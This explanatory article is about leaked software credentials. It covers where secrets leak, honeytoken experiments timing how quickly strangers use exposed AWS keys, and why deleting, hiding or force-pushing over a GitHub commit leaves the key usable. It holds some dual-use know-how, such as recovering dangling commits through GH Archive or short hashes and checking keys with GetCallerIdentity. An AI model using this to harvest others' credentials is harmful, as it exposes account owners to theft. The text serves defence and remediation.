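# Leaked credentials: why they must be revoked rather than deleted

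## What is a leaked credential, and where do leaks happen?

A credential is a piece of data that gives access to a computer system to anyone who presents it or can prove they hold it. Passwords are the most familiar kind, but programs use credentials too. For example, an online shop's website needs one to charge a customer's card, another to email the receipt and a third to reach the shop's database. A credential leaks when it ends up somewhere an unauthorised person could copy it, such as a public web page or a message in a crowded chat channel.

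Programmers usually call credentials "secrets", and security companies use the two words interchangeably. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, is written for people who build login systems and defines "credential" more narrowly, as a record that ties a person's identity to their means of logging in. The broad sense is more common in writing about leaks.

### Passwords, keys and tokens

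A password is a string of characters that a person can memorise and type in to show who they are. An API key does a similar job for a program. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program may send to another. For example, a weather app requests a forecast through the weather company's API and includes its key, a long random string, so that the company knows which account to bill. The key is stored in a file that the program can read rather than memorised, and people copy, share and publish files without looking at every line.

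A token is also a string that a program presents, but a service typically issues it after somebody has logged in or approved a request. When a person allows a calendar app to read their email, the email service gives the app a token, and the app never learns the password. Tokens often expire and often have a narrow scope. A credential's scope is what it permits its holder to do, which might be to read one folder or to delete every file a company owns, so leaks of two similar-looking strings can differ greatly in seriousness.

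A private key is mathematically linked to a public key, which its owner can share with anyone. To log in, the owner uses the private key to answer a new challenge from the server, and the server checks the answer with the public key. The private key is never sent over the network, but it can still leak because it is stored in a file. GitHub, the world's largest host of software code, lets outside programs called GitHub Apps log in this way. Mascellino (2026), in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate*, reported that GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, had found 474 leaked GitHub App keys that still worked, some with administrator access.

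The provider is the service that issued the credential and decides whether to accept it. The weather company is the provider for the weather app's key, and a firm is its own provider for the password to its own database. A credential is valid as long as its provider accepts it.

Most API keys and tokens are "bearer" credentials, meaning they work for anyone who holds them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys* puts API keys in the same class. Some providers let the owner restrict where a key will work, which helps, but by default a copy works as well as the original because nothing about the string shows who is holding it.

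Copying a credential leaves the original unchanged, so the owner notices nothing. Security people therefore distinguish exposure from misuse. A credential is exposed if it has been somewhere an unauthorised person could have copied it, whether or not anyone did. The owner can often establish that a credential was exposed, but seldom whether anyone copied it.

### Recalling a secret and cancelling its power

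When a program sends a request with a token attached, the server checks the token before it answers. Under Jones and Hardt's standard, the server returns an error instead of the data if the token has expired or the provider has revoked it. The token gives access only if it passes this check, which the provider controls.

A leaked API key cannot be recalled, and a stranger may keep a copy forever. But the key works only while the provider accepts it, and the provider can revoke it the same day. A leaked medical record has no such remedy, because the harm lies in a stranger knowing the patient's diagnosis, and no clinic can cancel the diagnosis or issue a new one.

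Deletion means removing the visible copies of a credential from a file, history, page or message. It does not change what the credential gives access to. Revocation means making the system that accepts the credential reject it from then on. Rotation means replacing a credential that is still in use. The owner issues a new one, switches every program and person that relied on the old one to it, and then revokes the old one.

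The word "delete" can be confusing because it sometimes means revocation. Google Cloud describes rotation as creating new keys, updating the applications and deleting the old keys. Deleting a key in this sense removes it from the provider's list, which revokes it, while deleting it from a source file leaves it working. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* tells users to revoke or rotate a leaked secret first, and adds that removing the old copies may then be unnecessary.

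Some private keys decrypt data, and anyone with both the key and a copy of the encrypted files can read them without anyone's permission. Such a key is more like the medical record.

### Where the copies end up

Much of the evidence about leaks comes from Git, a free program that developers use to track changes to their code. A repository is a project's folder together with the history of every change to it. Developers save each change, or set of changes, as a commit, then push (send) their commits from their own computers to a shared server such as GitHub. Anyone on the internet can read and copy a public repository, but only the owner and people the owner admits can see a private one. Developers often hardcode credentials, meaning they type them straight into the code, because this is the quickest way to make a program run. Every copy of that code then contains the credential. According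 to GitHub's *Secret leakage risks*, the credential also stays in the history after somebody removes it from the current version.

**Public repositories.** In May 2026, GitGuardian found a public repository named "Private CISA". In it, a contractor for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's authority on keeping systems secure, had published 844 megabytes of the agency's data. Krebs (2026), in *Lessons Learned from CISA’s Recent GitHub Leak*, reports that a file titled "importantAWStokens" contained administrator credentials for three servers in Amazon's cloud for government customers, and that another contained plain-text usernames and passwords for dozens of internal systems. The repository had been public for almost six months. CISA acknowledged the warning quickly but took more than 48 hours to invalidate the Amazon keys.

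**Private repositories.** An intruder who gets into a private repository can take the credentials stored there. In October 2025, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a criminal group took 570 gigabytes of data from 28,000 internal repositories of the consulting arm of Red Hat, a large software company. The data included reports on client projects, with API keys, database credentials and network settings belonging to some of the about 800 affected organisations. The group said it had used these credentials to get into the clients' own systems.

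**Build logs.** After each push, many companies have a server automatically build and test the new code and log what it did. The server needs real credentials for this. Suppose an engineer adds a line that prints all the settings, to find out why last night's build failed. The database password is now in the log, and anyone with access to the log can read it. GitHub lists build logs among the places credentials spread to. A token in a web address can leak in a similar way, because servers routinely record the addresses that programs request. In 2012, Jones and Hardt advised against putting tokens in web addresses for this reason.

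**Chat and ticket systems.** In a typical case, an engineer asks for the production password during an outage, and a colleague pastes it into a Slack channel or a ticket in Jira, a task-tracking program. GitGuardian attributes many such leaks to this urgency, which would explain why they tend to involve important systems. By the company's own risk score, 56.7% of the incidents it found only in such tools were critical, compared with 43.7% of those it found only in code.

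**Container images.** A container image is a bundle that holds a program and everything it needs to run the same way on any machine. If a developer packs an image from a folder that contains a file of credentials, every copy of the image includes that file. GitGuardian searched Docker registries (online stores for container images) that their owners had left open to the web without a login, and found 23,000 secrets, 15% of which worked. Roughly 18% of the registries went offline within weeks, but in several cases the credentials from them still worked because the owners had not revoked them.

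**Published packages.** Phone apps, browser extensions and code editor add-ons are distributed as packages of files that anyone can download and read. A developer who hardcodes an email service key into a phone app therefore ships that key to every user. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies of credential leaks in all three.

Credentials can leak when a website is prepared for publication. Modern web pages include code that runs in the visitor's browser. Before publication, a build tool merges the developers' source files into a few large ones, and it may copy in a key from a settings file. A scan of the repository can miss a key added at this stage. Demir and colleagues scanned 10 million websites and found a bank's cloud credentials in a public file of web code. Regulators class the bank as important to the global financial system. The credentials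 gave full control of several services, including the bank's databases and the vault for its other secrets.

**Web crawls.** Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that developers of large language models use as training data. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, downloaded the December 2024 archive, 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion pages, and scanned all of it for credentials. The scanner tried each candidate on the service it seemed to belong to, and Leon counted only those that logged in successfully. He found 11,908 on 2.76 million pages, because some were repeated many times. One key for WalkScore, a service that rates neighbourhoods for walking, appeared 57,029 times. Nearly 1,500 were keys to Mailchimp, a mass-mailing service, and a thief could use one to send fraudulent email in a company's name or to take its data.

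The title of that study slightly overstates its scope, since Leon searched the general archive and had no access to DeepSeek's own files. Demir and colleagues add that Leon's count could be too high, because it does not separate sensitive keys from those that are safe to publish on web pages. It could also be too low, because the archive stores pages as the server first sends them and so misses any credential that arrives later, when the page's program runs. These objections make the exact total uncertain but do not change the main finding that working credentials were in the training data and everyone who had downloaded the archive had a copy.

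Collections of code for training language models hold far more. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) covers The Stack v3, a snapshot of 224 million public repositories assembled for this purpose. The company, which employs Leon and makes the scanner, tested the candidate credentials in July 2026, almost a year after the snapshot closed, and found that 543,699 still worked.

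### How many leaks there are, and who counts them

The broadest yearly count comes from GitGuardian, which monitors public commits on GitHub. It found 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets in 2025 commits, up 34% on 2024 and the largest yearly jump it has recorded. Much of the rise came from an increase in the amount of code. Public commits grew by about 43%, to 1.94 billion, so secrets per commit fell slightly. This happened even though commits written with the help of the AI coding tool Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the average rate over the year.

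GitGuardian sells detection tools and advertises them in its report, so it has an interest in large numbers. Just over 55% of the secrets matched the known format of a particular service, such as a fixed prefix. The rest are "generic" secrets, such as passwords and private keys, which have no standard format, so software has to identify them by their randomness and context. The company filters out false alarms with a machine-learning model, adds a further check for the detectors most prone to error, and excludes repositories with abnormally high counts. It also reran the current method on data back to 2021, which makes the 34% figure more reliable than one from comparing two old reports. The company says its filter is about 99% precise, based on its own internal tests.

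Some of the 28.65 million secrets counted in public code may never have worked. GitGuardian tested the secrets it found on exposed Docker registries and company code servers, and between 12% and 15% worked. The rate may differ for public commits, and many credentials belong to services that outsiders cannot test. Still, the count is best read as a measure of how often people put secrets into public code, and it surely overstates how many usable keys they leaked.

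At least one secret turned up in 32.2% of companies' internal repositories, against 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian thinks developers take less care when they believe no outsider is looking. That seems right, but the gap probably also exists partly because many public repositories are small hobby projects with nothing to log in to. The internal figure presumably comes from organisations that gave GitGuardian access to their code, and it is hard to say whether they are more or less careful than the average firm.

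Credentials also leak outside code. Of the internal incidents in 2025, 68% involved only code, 28% involved only Slack, Jira and similar tools, and 4% involved both. A search of repositories alone would have missed that 28%. GitGuardian suspects that many companies now keep credentials out of their code by storing them in a vault, but that employees then paste them to one another in chat.

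## How quickly do strangers find and use a leaked credential?

When someone pushes an Amazon cloud key to a public GitHub repository, a stranger's program often tries it within minutes. The same kind of key leaked on other sites can go unused for days. Researchers have measured this by leaking keys on purpose and recording each use. Nearly all of these experiments used Amazon keys, so there is much less evidence about passwords and other credentials.

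### How harvesting works

Harvesters are people who collect leaked credentials with software. Their programs find newly published files, pick out the strings that look like credentials, and check which ones work.

GitHub makes finding leaked credentials easy because it publishes a feed of public activity that any program can request. The feed lists new pushes and repositories that have just become public. GitHub delayed the feed by five minutes in August 2018, according to its *Public events API delayed by five minutes* (2018). ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) explains that the delay gives GitHub's own scanner a head start on attackers. More recent GitHub documentation puts the delay at 30 seconds to six hours, depending on the time of day. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that the feed would carry less detail about each push but would still identify the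 push so that a program could look up the rest.

A harvester can use GitHub's search instead. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) did this for almost six months from October 2017 in *How Bad Can It Git?*. They searched GitHub for strings that tend to appear in or near keys, downloaded the matching files and scanned them on their own computers. GitHub allowed each user only 30 searches a minute, but one account running every search each half hour still caught 99% of new matching files.

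Programs can search millions of files for leaked keys because many keys start with a fixed prefix. The ID of a long-term key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, starts with "AKIA", and Google's API keys start with "AIza". The rest is random, so the prefix does not help anyone guess a key. An AWS key also has a secret part with no prefix, but Meli and colleagues found that they could usually locate it once they had the ID. They left out passwords, which have no such prefix.

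The harvester's last step is to check that the credential works by sending the provider a single request that changes nothing. For AWS, this is usually GetCallerIdentity, which returns the account that the key belongs to if the key is valid.

Defenders and researchers also search for leaked credentials and test them. JFrog, a software company, scanned more than 8 million published packages and container images for tokens and sent each provider a minimal request to see which were active. In January 2020 an AWS engineer put passwords, AWS keys and identity documents in a public repository. A scanner run by the security company UpGuard flagged it half an hour after the upload, according to the company's *Identity and Access Misstep* (2020), and the repository was no longer public by the end of the day. The first stranger to try a leaked key may therefore be a thief or someone about to warn the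 owner, and the key's log often looks the same in both cases.

### Planting keys to see who takes them

A honeytoken is a real but harmless credential planted to record any use of it. Companies hide honeytokens in their own systems as alarms. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* describes an intrusion at the software company in which the alert from a planted AWS key showed staff exactly where the intruder had got in.

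AWS keys make good bait. The owner can remove all of a key's permissions and still see attempts to use it in AWS's logs. Thieves want these keys because a working one may let them rent powerful servers at the owner's expense, typically to mine cryptocurrency.

Honeytoken experiments probably undercount the people who find a key. A honeytoken records only use, so a person who copies the key and never tries it leaves no trace. Conference Intel's *Sweet Deception*, a summary of a 2025 talk by Nick Frichette of the monitoring company Datadog, adds that AWS's main log omits some kinds of request and that some honeytokens can be recognized by the account names behind them.

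### Tests on GitHub, 2018 to 2024

One of the earliest tests came from Atlassian, a maker of tools for programmers. *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens*, by Bourke and Grzelak, describes publishing a new AWS key every half hour for about a week on a code host and on a text-sharing site, which *Profiling the abuse of exposed secrets in public repositories* (Mouw, 2020) identifies as GitHub and Pastebin. Strangers used 82% of the keys on the code host, and each was first used 30 minutes after publication, give or take 15 seconds. Such regular timing suggests a program, and Bourke and Grzelak suspected that new files took half an hour to appear in the site's search. On the text-sharing site, strangers tried only 9% of the keys, 12 to 48 hours after publication. But each page there drew about 60 views in its first few minutes, so somebody had probably copied the keys long before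 anyone used them.

The often-repeated figure of one minute comes from a 2020 test by Comparitech, a website that reviews security products. According to *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*, the first attacker found a key in a minute and had listed the account's servers, users and permissions within four minutes. Comparitech then published a second key with different permissions. Within a minute, it drew more than 1,000 attempts to start servers, all of the largest available size, before AWS suspended the user. The requests came from 547 internet addresses, and most arrived in the first hour.

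Comparitech does not report how many keys it published or how long a typical one lasted, so one minute is best read as the fastest case. That is also shorter than the five-minute delay on GitHub's main feed at the time, so the attackers may have used search or one of GitHub's other feeds, which still ran in real time.

Mouw, at the University of Amsterdam, tested this in two rounds. In the first, Mouw put 20 keys on GitHub, each inside a large upload of code, and left them up for either two hours or about a day. Strangers used four, the fastest after 45 minutes. In the second, Mouw used newly created accounts, added each key in its own small commit, and wrote it in the standard form that AWS tools expect. Strangers used all ten keys on GitHub, the fastest after just under three minutes, but in one of the five repositories nobody tried a key for almost 15 hours. The paper is dated February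 2020 but cites pages from as late as February 2021.

AWS had restricted the first-round keys within a minute of their upload, and Mouw removed that restriction in the second round. Because so many things changed at once, it is impossible to tell which change caused the different result. Mouw suspected the small commits and the standard format. The second round also included ten plain-text passwords, which nobody used.

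In August 2023, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, followed a group that mined cryptocurrency on other people's AWS accounts. Unit 42's *CloudKeys in the Air* reports that the group used a key within five minutes of its upload to GitHub. The researchers had removed the key from the current version of the file right after uploading it, but the group found it in the repository's history. AWS restricted the key within two minutes, so the researchers had to lift the restriction to see what the group would do next. The group's software made more than 400 requests in seven minutes, first examining the account and then starting servers around the world.

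The same investigation found that the group did not use every leaked key, which affects how to interpret other researchers' tests. The group ignored keys that the researchers had disguised with Base64, a simple, reversible text encoding. It also appeared to keep a list of AWS accounts that leaked keys suspiciously often and to skip them, so the researchers had to create new accounts for each attempt. A test that plants many keys from one account may therefore measure only the less careful harvesters.

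*What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?* (Pack, 2024), published by the SANS Internet Storm Center in March, describes a smaller test with one honeytoken on GitHub and another in the code of an online shop. Alerts from the GitHub key began within minutes and soon came so often that Pack switched them off, but a single company triggered almost all of them. Pack said in The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 4.6.24* (2024) that the repository was named "Canaries" and had a note saying it was for research, so careful thieves had good reason to stay away. Somebody tried the shop's key once, after three days. Pack points out that a program could have collected it much earlier, and that two keys are too few for a general rule.

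### Does it matter which site the key is on?

Most people run these tests on GitHub. In an April 2024 test described on ramimac.me, a key posted on GitLab, a smaller rival, went unused for a week. The post suggests that harvesters go where most of the public code is, and that GitLab has no equally convenient feed. Mouw's results fit this explanation. Nobody used the keys on GitLab or Bitbucket, another code host, in either round, and neither site offered a free way to search all its public repositories at once.

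The press reported two broader tests in 2024. In the first, the consultancy Cybenari left one AWS honeytoken in each of about a dozen places. ThreatDown's *You have one minute to save your leaked AWS credentials* lists the fastest times, and prog.world's *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets?* contains a translation of the researcher's own account. In the second, Clutch Security left AWS keys on code hosts, package registries (sites where programmers download ready-made code) and forums, as Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* reported in December 2024. The two companies' results differ for several sites.

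| Site | Cybenari: first use | Clutch Security: first use |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub repository | 127 seconds | Within minutes |
| PyPI (Python packages) | 119 seconds | Within hours |
| npm (JavaScript packages) | Under 60 seconds | Never |
| Docker Hub (container images) | 6.9 days | Within minutes |
| Pastebin (shared text) | 50 minutes | Within hours |
| GitLab | Never | 1 to 5 days |
| JSFiddle (web code snippets) | Never | 1 to 5 days |

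Clutch also found that strangers first used keys after one to five days on Stack Overflow, Reddit, Quora, Crates.io (which hosts Rust packages) and public GitHub Gists (short shared snippets). They first used keys on Postman's developer forum after several hours, and nobody used the keys in private Gists.

Only GitHub has a short time in both columns. Cybenari's test used one key per site, so luck could explain much of the disagreement for the other sites. Some of the fast results on package registries may be harmless. Cybenari's researcher notes that various services automatically download and run every new package, and that running the planted package would set off its honeytoken. These automatic runs cannot explain all the fast results, because one address tried several different AWS requests with keys from both PyPI and npm.

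In its press release, published in Journal of Cyber Policy as *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds*, Clutch says attackers compromised keys on busy sites "within seconds", while Help Net Security reports that it took a few minutes. Clutch also says that replacing keys every hour was useless, since attackers took the new ones just as often. But Clutch published each replacement key too, so its test is little evidence about whether it helps to replace a leaked key and keep the new one private.

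### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a test from around 2025 in which the security company Entro posted working AWS keys with limited permissions on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. The first attempt to use a key came after 9 minutes, and the average was 17 minutes. Some of the intruders wanted AI models. One checked the account's spending, another listed the models it could use, and there were hundreds of attempts to run a model at Entro's expense. Entro saw no GetCallerIdentity requests and suspects that attackers avoid that check because defenders watch for it. Cabra doesn't give the number of keys or separate times for each site.

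CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) measures a later stage, from when a stranger's program reads a key to when somebody tries it. The test, run in May 2026, used a decoy server set up to look like one running AI software, with AWS honeytokens in its settings files. In six cases, somebody tried the key on AWS between about 30 and 105 seconds after it was read. A seventh took 37 minutes, perhaps because the key sat in a queue. These times don't include how long the key was exposed before it was read. Some of the machines that tried the keys had never contacted the decoy server, so the first collector must have passed the keys on. One group was still checking a key 17 hours after the server had gone offline.

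### The Codatus experiment

Most of these tests involved new uploads, but a company can also expose its credentials by making an existing private repository public. Codatus tested this case in *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026). It put a live AWS key in each of 75 repositories and made each one public for one of five durations, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, before hiding it again. It used 15 repositories for each duration.

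The earliest use came 6 minutes after a repository became public, and most first visits came at around 8 minutes. No outsider used a key from the repositories that were public for only 60 seconds. peternovakdev, who ran the experiment, had expected a minute to be long enough for someone to find and use a key, and agreed with commenters that the reason was probably a delay before repositories show up. GitHub's delayed feed would explain both results.

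Outsiders used the keys 139 times in total, but only three parties were responsible:

- One operation with two internet addresses made 126 of the uses. It did nothing except check that keys from 32 repositories still worked, and it repeated the checks for a day.
- One machine running TruffleHog, Truffle Security's free scanner, checked the keys from eight repositories once each.
- One machine made the remaining five uses, on keys from two repositories. It listed the account's servers and databases, and this was the only exploration of the account in the whole experiment.

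Of the 139 uses, 38 came after the repository was private again, because hiding a repository does not delete copies that other people already have.

The parties used keys from at most 42 of the 75 repositories, even if no two of them used a key from the same one. Of the 60 keys that remain after excluding the 15 that were public for a minute, at least 18 went unused. Codatus does not break the results down by length of exposure, so it is unclear whether those 18 were exposed for the shorter periods.

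AWS also restricted all the keys in the 60-second repositories after GitHub's scanner reported them, but in Codatus's experiment this took between 4.5 and 9 hours. Unit 42 and Mouw saw AWS act within two minutes. In ramimac.me's GitLab test, with secret scanning switched on, the restriction took 22 seconds. The most likely reason for the difference is that those keys were in new uploads, whereas Codatus changed the visibility of existing repositories. Mouw found a similar gap on Bitbucket, where making a private repository public did not trigger the restriction at all.

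At the time, Codatus was developing a paid service that alerts customers to changes in repository settings, so it stood to benefit if this kind of exposure looked alarming. The experiment's author acknowledged the connection when a reader called the post an advertisement. Codatus's numbers are less alarming than its headline claim that the internet starts reading after six minutes.

### Why the results differ

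The Codatus test suggests that how a repository became public matters. The form of the credential matters too. Harvesters' programs most easily find a plain AWS key in its usual format. They can miss an encoded key, and a password has no format to match, though strangers can still find one. As a student, Pack uploaded a script to GitHub that contained the address and password of a spare email account, and login attempts soon followed.

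Harvesters first used credentials leaked on GitHub after 30 minutes in Atlassian's test, one minute in Comparitech's and six in Codatus's, with no clear trend over the years. GitHub has changed its feed in that time and the researchers used different methods, so comparing these times cannot establish whether harvesters are getting faster.

Researchers also report different statistics. Comparitech and Cybenari give the fastest time among many keys, which will always look worse than the typical time. Entro's average was almost twice its fastest time, and the times in Mouw's second round ranged from three minutes to more than a day.

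The numbers also depend on whether a validity check counts as an attack. Codatus recorded 139 attacks if such checks count, but only five if an attack means looking around inside the account. Checking a stranger's key is still an unauthorised use of it, and a thief usually has to check a key before exploiting it. But security companies also run these checks, and one of them may have caused most of the many alerts Pack received.

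### Where "within minutes" holds

Strangers can find and use an AWS key within minutes if it is in plain text in a public GitHub repository. Comparitech, Mouw, Unit 42, Pack, Cybenari, Clutch and Codatus all saw a first use there within six minutes or "within minutes". An owner who notices the mistake more than a few minutes later should assume that somebody already has the key. The 60-second result from Codatus offers little reassurance, since Comparitech's first attacker needed only a minute.

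Strangers do not quickly use every key leaked on GitHub. They never used 16 of the 20 keys in Mouw's first round, and the keys that Truffle Security found still working in 2026 had a median age of five years. On GitLab, ordinary websites and discussion forums, the evidence suggests that strangers take days to use a key, or there is no recorded use at all. There is hardly any evidence of how quickly strangers use API keys from other providers, though many of these keys have recognisable formats and the same programs could find them.

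The evidence that strangers abuse leaked credentials within minutes is weaker than the evidence that they try them within minutes. Comparitech and Unit 42 saw attackers try to start servers almost at once, and AWS says that exposed long-term credentials are the most common way in among the account break-ins its response team investigates. In the Codatus test, however, nobody tried to start a server or take anything.

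An owner who finds no use of a leaked key in the log still knows little about who has a copy. GitGuardian emailed Codatus about keys in nine of the repositories, but Codatus could not link any of the 139 recorded uses to GitGuardian.

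## Why does deleting a leaked credential not make it safe?

Deleting a leaked credential leaves it valid and removes only the copies that the owner can find and change. On GitHub there are usually more copies than developers expect, and some can stay on GitHub's servers after the owner has deleted every copy they can see.

Suppose a developer keeps the code for an online shop in a public GitHub repository. The developer commits a settings file containing the shop's payment key, pushes it, and notices the mistake ten minutes later. By then a colleague has downloaded the new commit, and strangers' programs may have done the same. A month before the leak, another user had also forked the repository, creating a copy under their own account that they can change freely. The developer never contacts the payment company, but instead pushes a new commit without the key, then rewrites the history,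 makes the repository private, and finally deletes it.

### How Git stores a file

According to the Git project's handbook, Git is at its core a store that takes in any content and returns a label for retrieving it later. The label is a hash, a 40-character string that Git calculates from the content, so different content gets a different hash.

A commit contains the hash of a snapshot of the project's files and the hash of the commit before it, so Git can work back from any commit to the start of the project. A branch is a pointer with a name, such as "main", attached to the hash of one commit. When a developer adds a commit, Git stores it and moves the pointer forward. To take a commit off a branch, Git moves the pointer back. The commit stays in storage, but if no other branch leads to it, it becomes a "dangling commit" and no longer appears in the project's history.

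A developer rewrites history by creating a second series of commits without the key and pointing the branch at the new series. Nobody can edit an old commit in place, because changing its content changes its hash, and every later commit depends on that hash.

### A new commit without the key

The developer removes the key from the settings file and pushes the corrected version. The key no longer appears in the file on the project's front page, but the previous commit, which still contains it, remains part of the branch. In an example from Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery*, a user adds a 5-megabyte file by mistake and removes it in the next commit. Everyone who clones the repository afterwards still downloads all 5 megabytes, because a clone (a full copy on their own computer) includes every version of every file.

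The payment key is therefore still in the public history, where anyone can open the earlier commit and read it. It is also in the colleague's clone and any copies that harvesters have taken, and it will be in every future clone. The commit that removed the key may even help a stranger find it, because GitHub shows the lines that each commit added and removed.

### A rewritten history and a force push

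Next, the developer moves the branch back to the commit before the leak and uploads it with a force push. The server normally rejects a push that would remove commits from the branch, which protects colleagues' work. A force push overrides this check and makes the server's branch match the developer's copy. The key disappears from the project's history page, and new clones no longer include it.

But GitHub still has the old commit. Anyone who puts its hash into a GitHub URL can open it, and GitHub shows a banner above it stating that the commit does not belong to any branch of the repository. On a personal computer, Git deletes dangling commits in a routine clean-up called garbage collection, usually after a few months. GitHub normally keeps them, according to GitHub's *Scaling Git's garbage collection* (2022), with occasional exceptions, mostly to remove passwords and keys.

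Deleting old data from a busy server is risky because people keep pushing new work. If GitHub starts to delete a dangling commit just as somebody pushes work that builds on it, the server can accept the push and then finish the deletion, leaving the new work dependent on something that no longer exists. Git lowers this risk by deleting only data that nobody has written recently, but it can't rule the problem out. In 2022 GitHub made large clean-ups easier and tried them on its own main codebase, where the number of stored items fell from nearly 60 million to 11.8 million. About four-fifths of the items had therefore been left over from old pushes and tests. GitHub still moves the removed data to a separate "limbo" repository in case it has to restore something.

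The force push also leaves copies in pull requests. A pull request is a proposal to add commits to a project, which other people can review first. GitHub keeps its own read-only pointer to the commits in each pull request, and a force push can't move it. If the developer had submitted the settings file through a pull request, the key would still be on the pull request's page.

### How strangers find a dangling commit

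A stranger needs a dangling commit's hash to open it. The full 40-character hash is impossible to guess, but GitHub also accepts a shortened one, with as few as four characters if no other commit in the repository starts with the same four. There are only 65,536 four-character combinations, and Truffle Security's scanner can try them all, though this takes a day or two for a single repository.

GitHub's public activity feed offers a quicker way. *Hidden GitHub Commits and How to Reveal Them*, a post by the security company Neodyme, explains that the feed records the hash of each pushed commit and keeps it after a force push. In January 2025, GitHub cut the time it keeps these records from 90 days to 30, as it announced in *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API, Atom feed* (2024). But an independent project called GH Archive has saved the feed for more than a decade. Anyone can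 download the archive, look up the hash of an old commit, and use it to get the contents from GitHub's servers. A stranger who never saw the payment key while it was on the branch could therefore find it years later.

In 2025, the security researcher Sharon Brizinov described doing this across all of GitHub in *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*. Brizinov searched the archive for pushes that contained no new commits, which usually means that somebody moved a branch back to an earlier point, as the developer in the example did. For every such push since 2020, Brizinov's program fetched the commit that the branch had pointed to before the push, scanned it and the commits leading up to it for secrets, and tested which secrets still worked.

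The scan found thousands of active secrets and earned Brizinov about $25,000 in bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. Credentials for MongoDB, a database program, were the most common, but Brizinov thinks most of them belonged to side projects by students and junior developers. GitHub tokens and AWS keys earned the largest bounties. The scan found more working secrets from recent years than from earlier ones, probably because many of the older secrets had expired or been revoked.

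One GitHub token belonged to a developer who had accidentally committed hidden configuration files. The token gave administrator access to every repository of Istio, a widely used open-source program that manages communication between the parts of large applications. Google, IBM and Red Hat are among its users. A thief could have used the token to add malicious code to Istio and publish it as an official release. The Istio team revoked the token soon after Brizinov reported it.

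Brizinov puts the number of working secrets in the thousands, while Leon, in the companion post *How to Scan Force Pushed Commits for Secrets*, puts it in the hundreds. Neither gives an exact figure. Brizinov's filter also skips pushes that contain a new commit, so it would miss a leak if the developer discarded the leaked commit and pushed a corrected one in the same step.

Leon also estimated the number of dangling commits. In a sample of 1,500 repositories, each push of this kind left an average of 3.68 dangling commits. The archive lists about 15 million such pushes, which suggests that tens of millions of dangling commits are still available. Most probably contain no secrets, since developers also use force pushes to tidy their work or undo a bad merge.

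GitHub can keep these commits for years, though not always forever. Brizinov, who believes it never removes them, found one that was still available after ten years. But Leon's scanner sometimes got an error showing that GitHub no longer had the commit, which he puts down to routine clean-up or a request to GitHub's support staff. An owner can't count on either having happened.

### Making the repository private

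The developer now makes the repository private. Strangers opening it get a "not found" error, but people with access can still read everything in it. The colleague still has the clone, and harvesters still have whatever they copied, which is how strangers could go on using Codatus's keys after it hid the repositories. Existing public forks also stay public, according to GitHub's *Forks*. If another user had forked the shop's code during the ten minutes after the leak, that fork would still show the key to everyone.

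Search engines may have copies too. The security company Lasso discovered this when Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot returned material from one of Lasso's own private repositories. The repository had briefly been public by mistake, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had saved its pages. Lasso then used GH Archive to list organisations' repositories that had been public at some point in 2024, picked out those that GitHub no longer showed, and searched Bing for saved pages (*Wayback Copilot*, 2025). It recovered material from 20,580 repositories and found more than 300 tokens, keys and other secrets. Lasso does not say how many still worked, but states in its press release (Lasso, 2025) that some gave access to companies' systems.

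Microsoft rated the problem as low severity but removed Bing's public links to saved pages. In January 2025, after that change, Lasso used Copilot to retrieve code from a repository that was no longer on GitHub. Lasso sells products that protect companies' AI systems, so it has a commercial reason to stress the role of Copilot. The basic problem is older than Copilot. A search engine can save any public page, and the page's owner can't delete that copy.

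Making a private repository public can expose a key that was deleted while it was private. Neodyme found that the activity feed still lists pushes from the private period. A developer might remove a key with a force push in the last few weeks before publication, believing that no outsider could learn the old commit's hash. Once the repository is public, anyone can look up the hash in the feed.

### Deleting the repository

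Finally, the developer deletes the repository. If it was private at the time, GitHub deletes its private forks too, but any public forks survive because they were separated from it earlier. The colleague's clone and the harvesters' copies also survive.

If the developer had deleted the repository while it was still public, a stranger could still have opened the leaked commit by adding its hash to the month-old fork's web address, even though the fork's owner has never seen the payment key. GitHub stores a repository and all its forks as one network with shared Git data. When the owner of a public repository deletes it, one of the public forks takes its place at the head of the network. Leon showed in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* (2024) that the deleted repository's commits remain available through any surviving fork, including commits that the fork's owner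 never downloaded.

Leon found that a major technology company had published a private key for an employee's GitHub account, which had wide access to the company's code. When he reported the leak, the company immediately deleted the repository. But somebody had forked it earlier, so Leon could still open the commit and read the key.

Commits from a deleted fork also remain available through the original repository. Leon found 40 valid API keys in deleted forks of three popular repositories belonging to a large AI company. Users seemed to have forked the code, typed their own keys into an example file, and deleted the fork when they finished their work. Three repositories are far too few to estimate how common this is, but Leon says the keys were easy to find.

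Private forks can leak credentials as well. Companies often develop a tool in a private repository and keep a private fork with extra features for their own use. If they later make the original public, GitHub splits the two into separate networks. Leon found that commits made to the private fork before the split were available through the public repository, while later ones were not. A key in one of those earlier commits would be exposed even though the fork had never been public.

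GitHub told reporters that this was "expected and documented behavior inherent to how fork networks work", according to TechTarget's *Researcher says deleted GitHub data can be accessed 'forever'*. Leon agreed that GitHub had documented it clearly, but complained that ordinary users reasonably expect deletion to destroy data and a private repository to keep strangers out. They disagree over whether documentation is enough when most users never read it.

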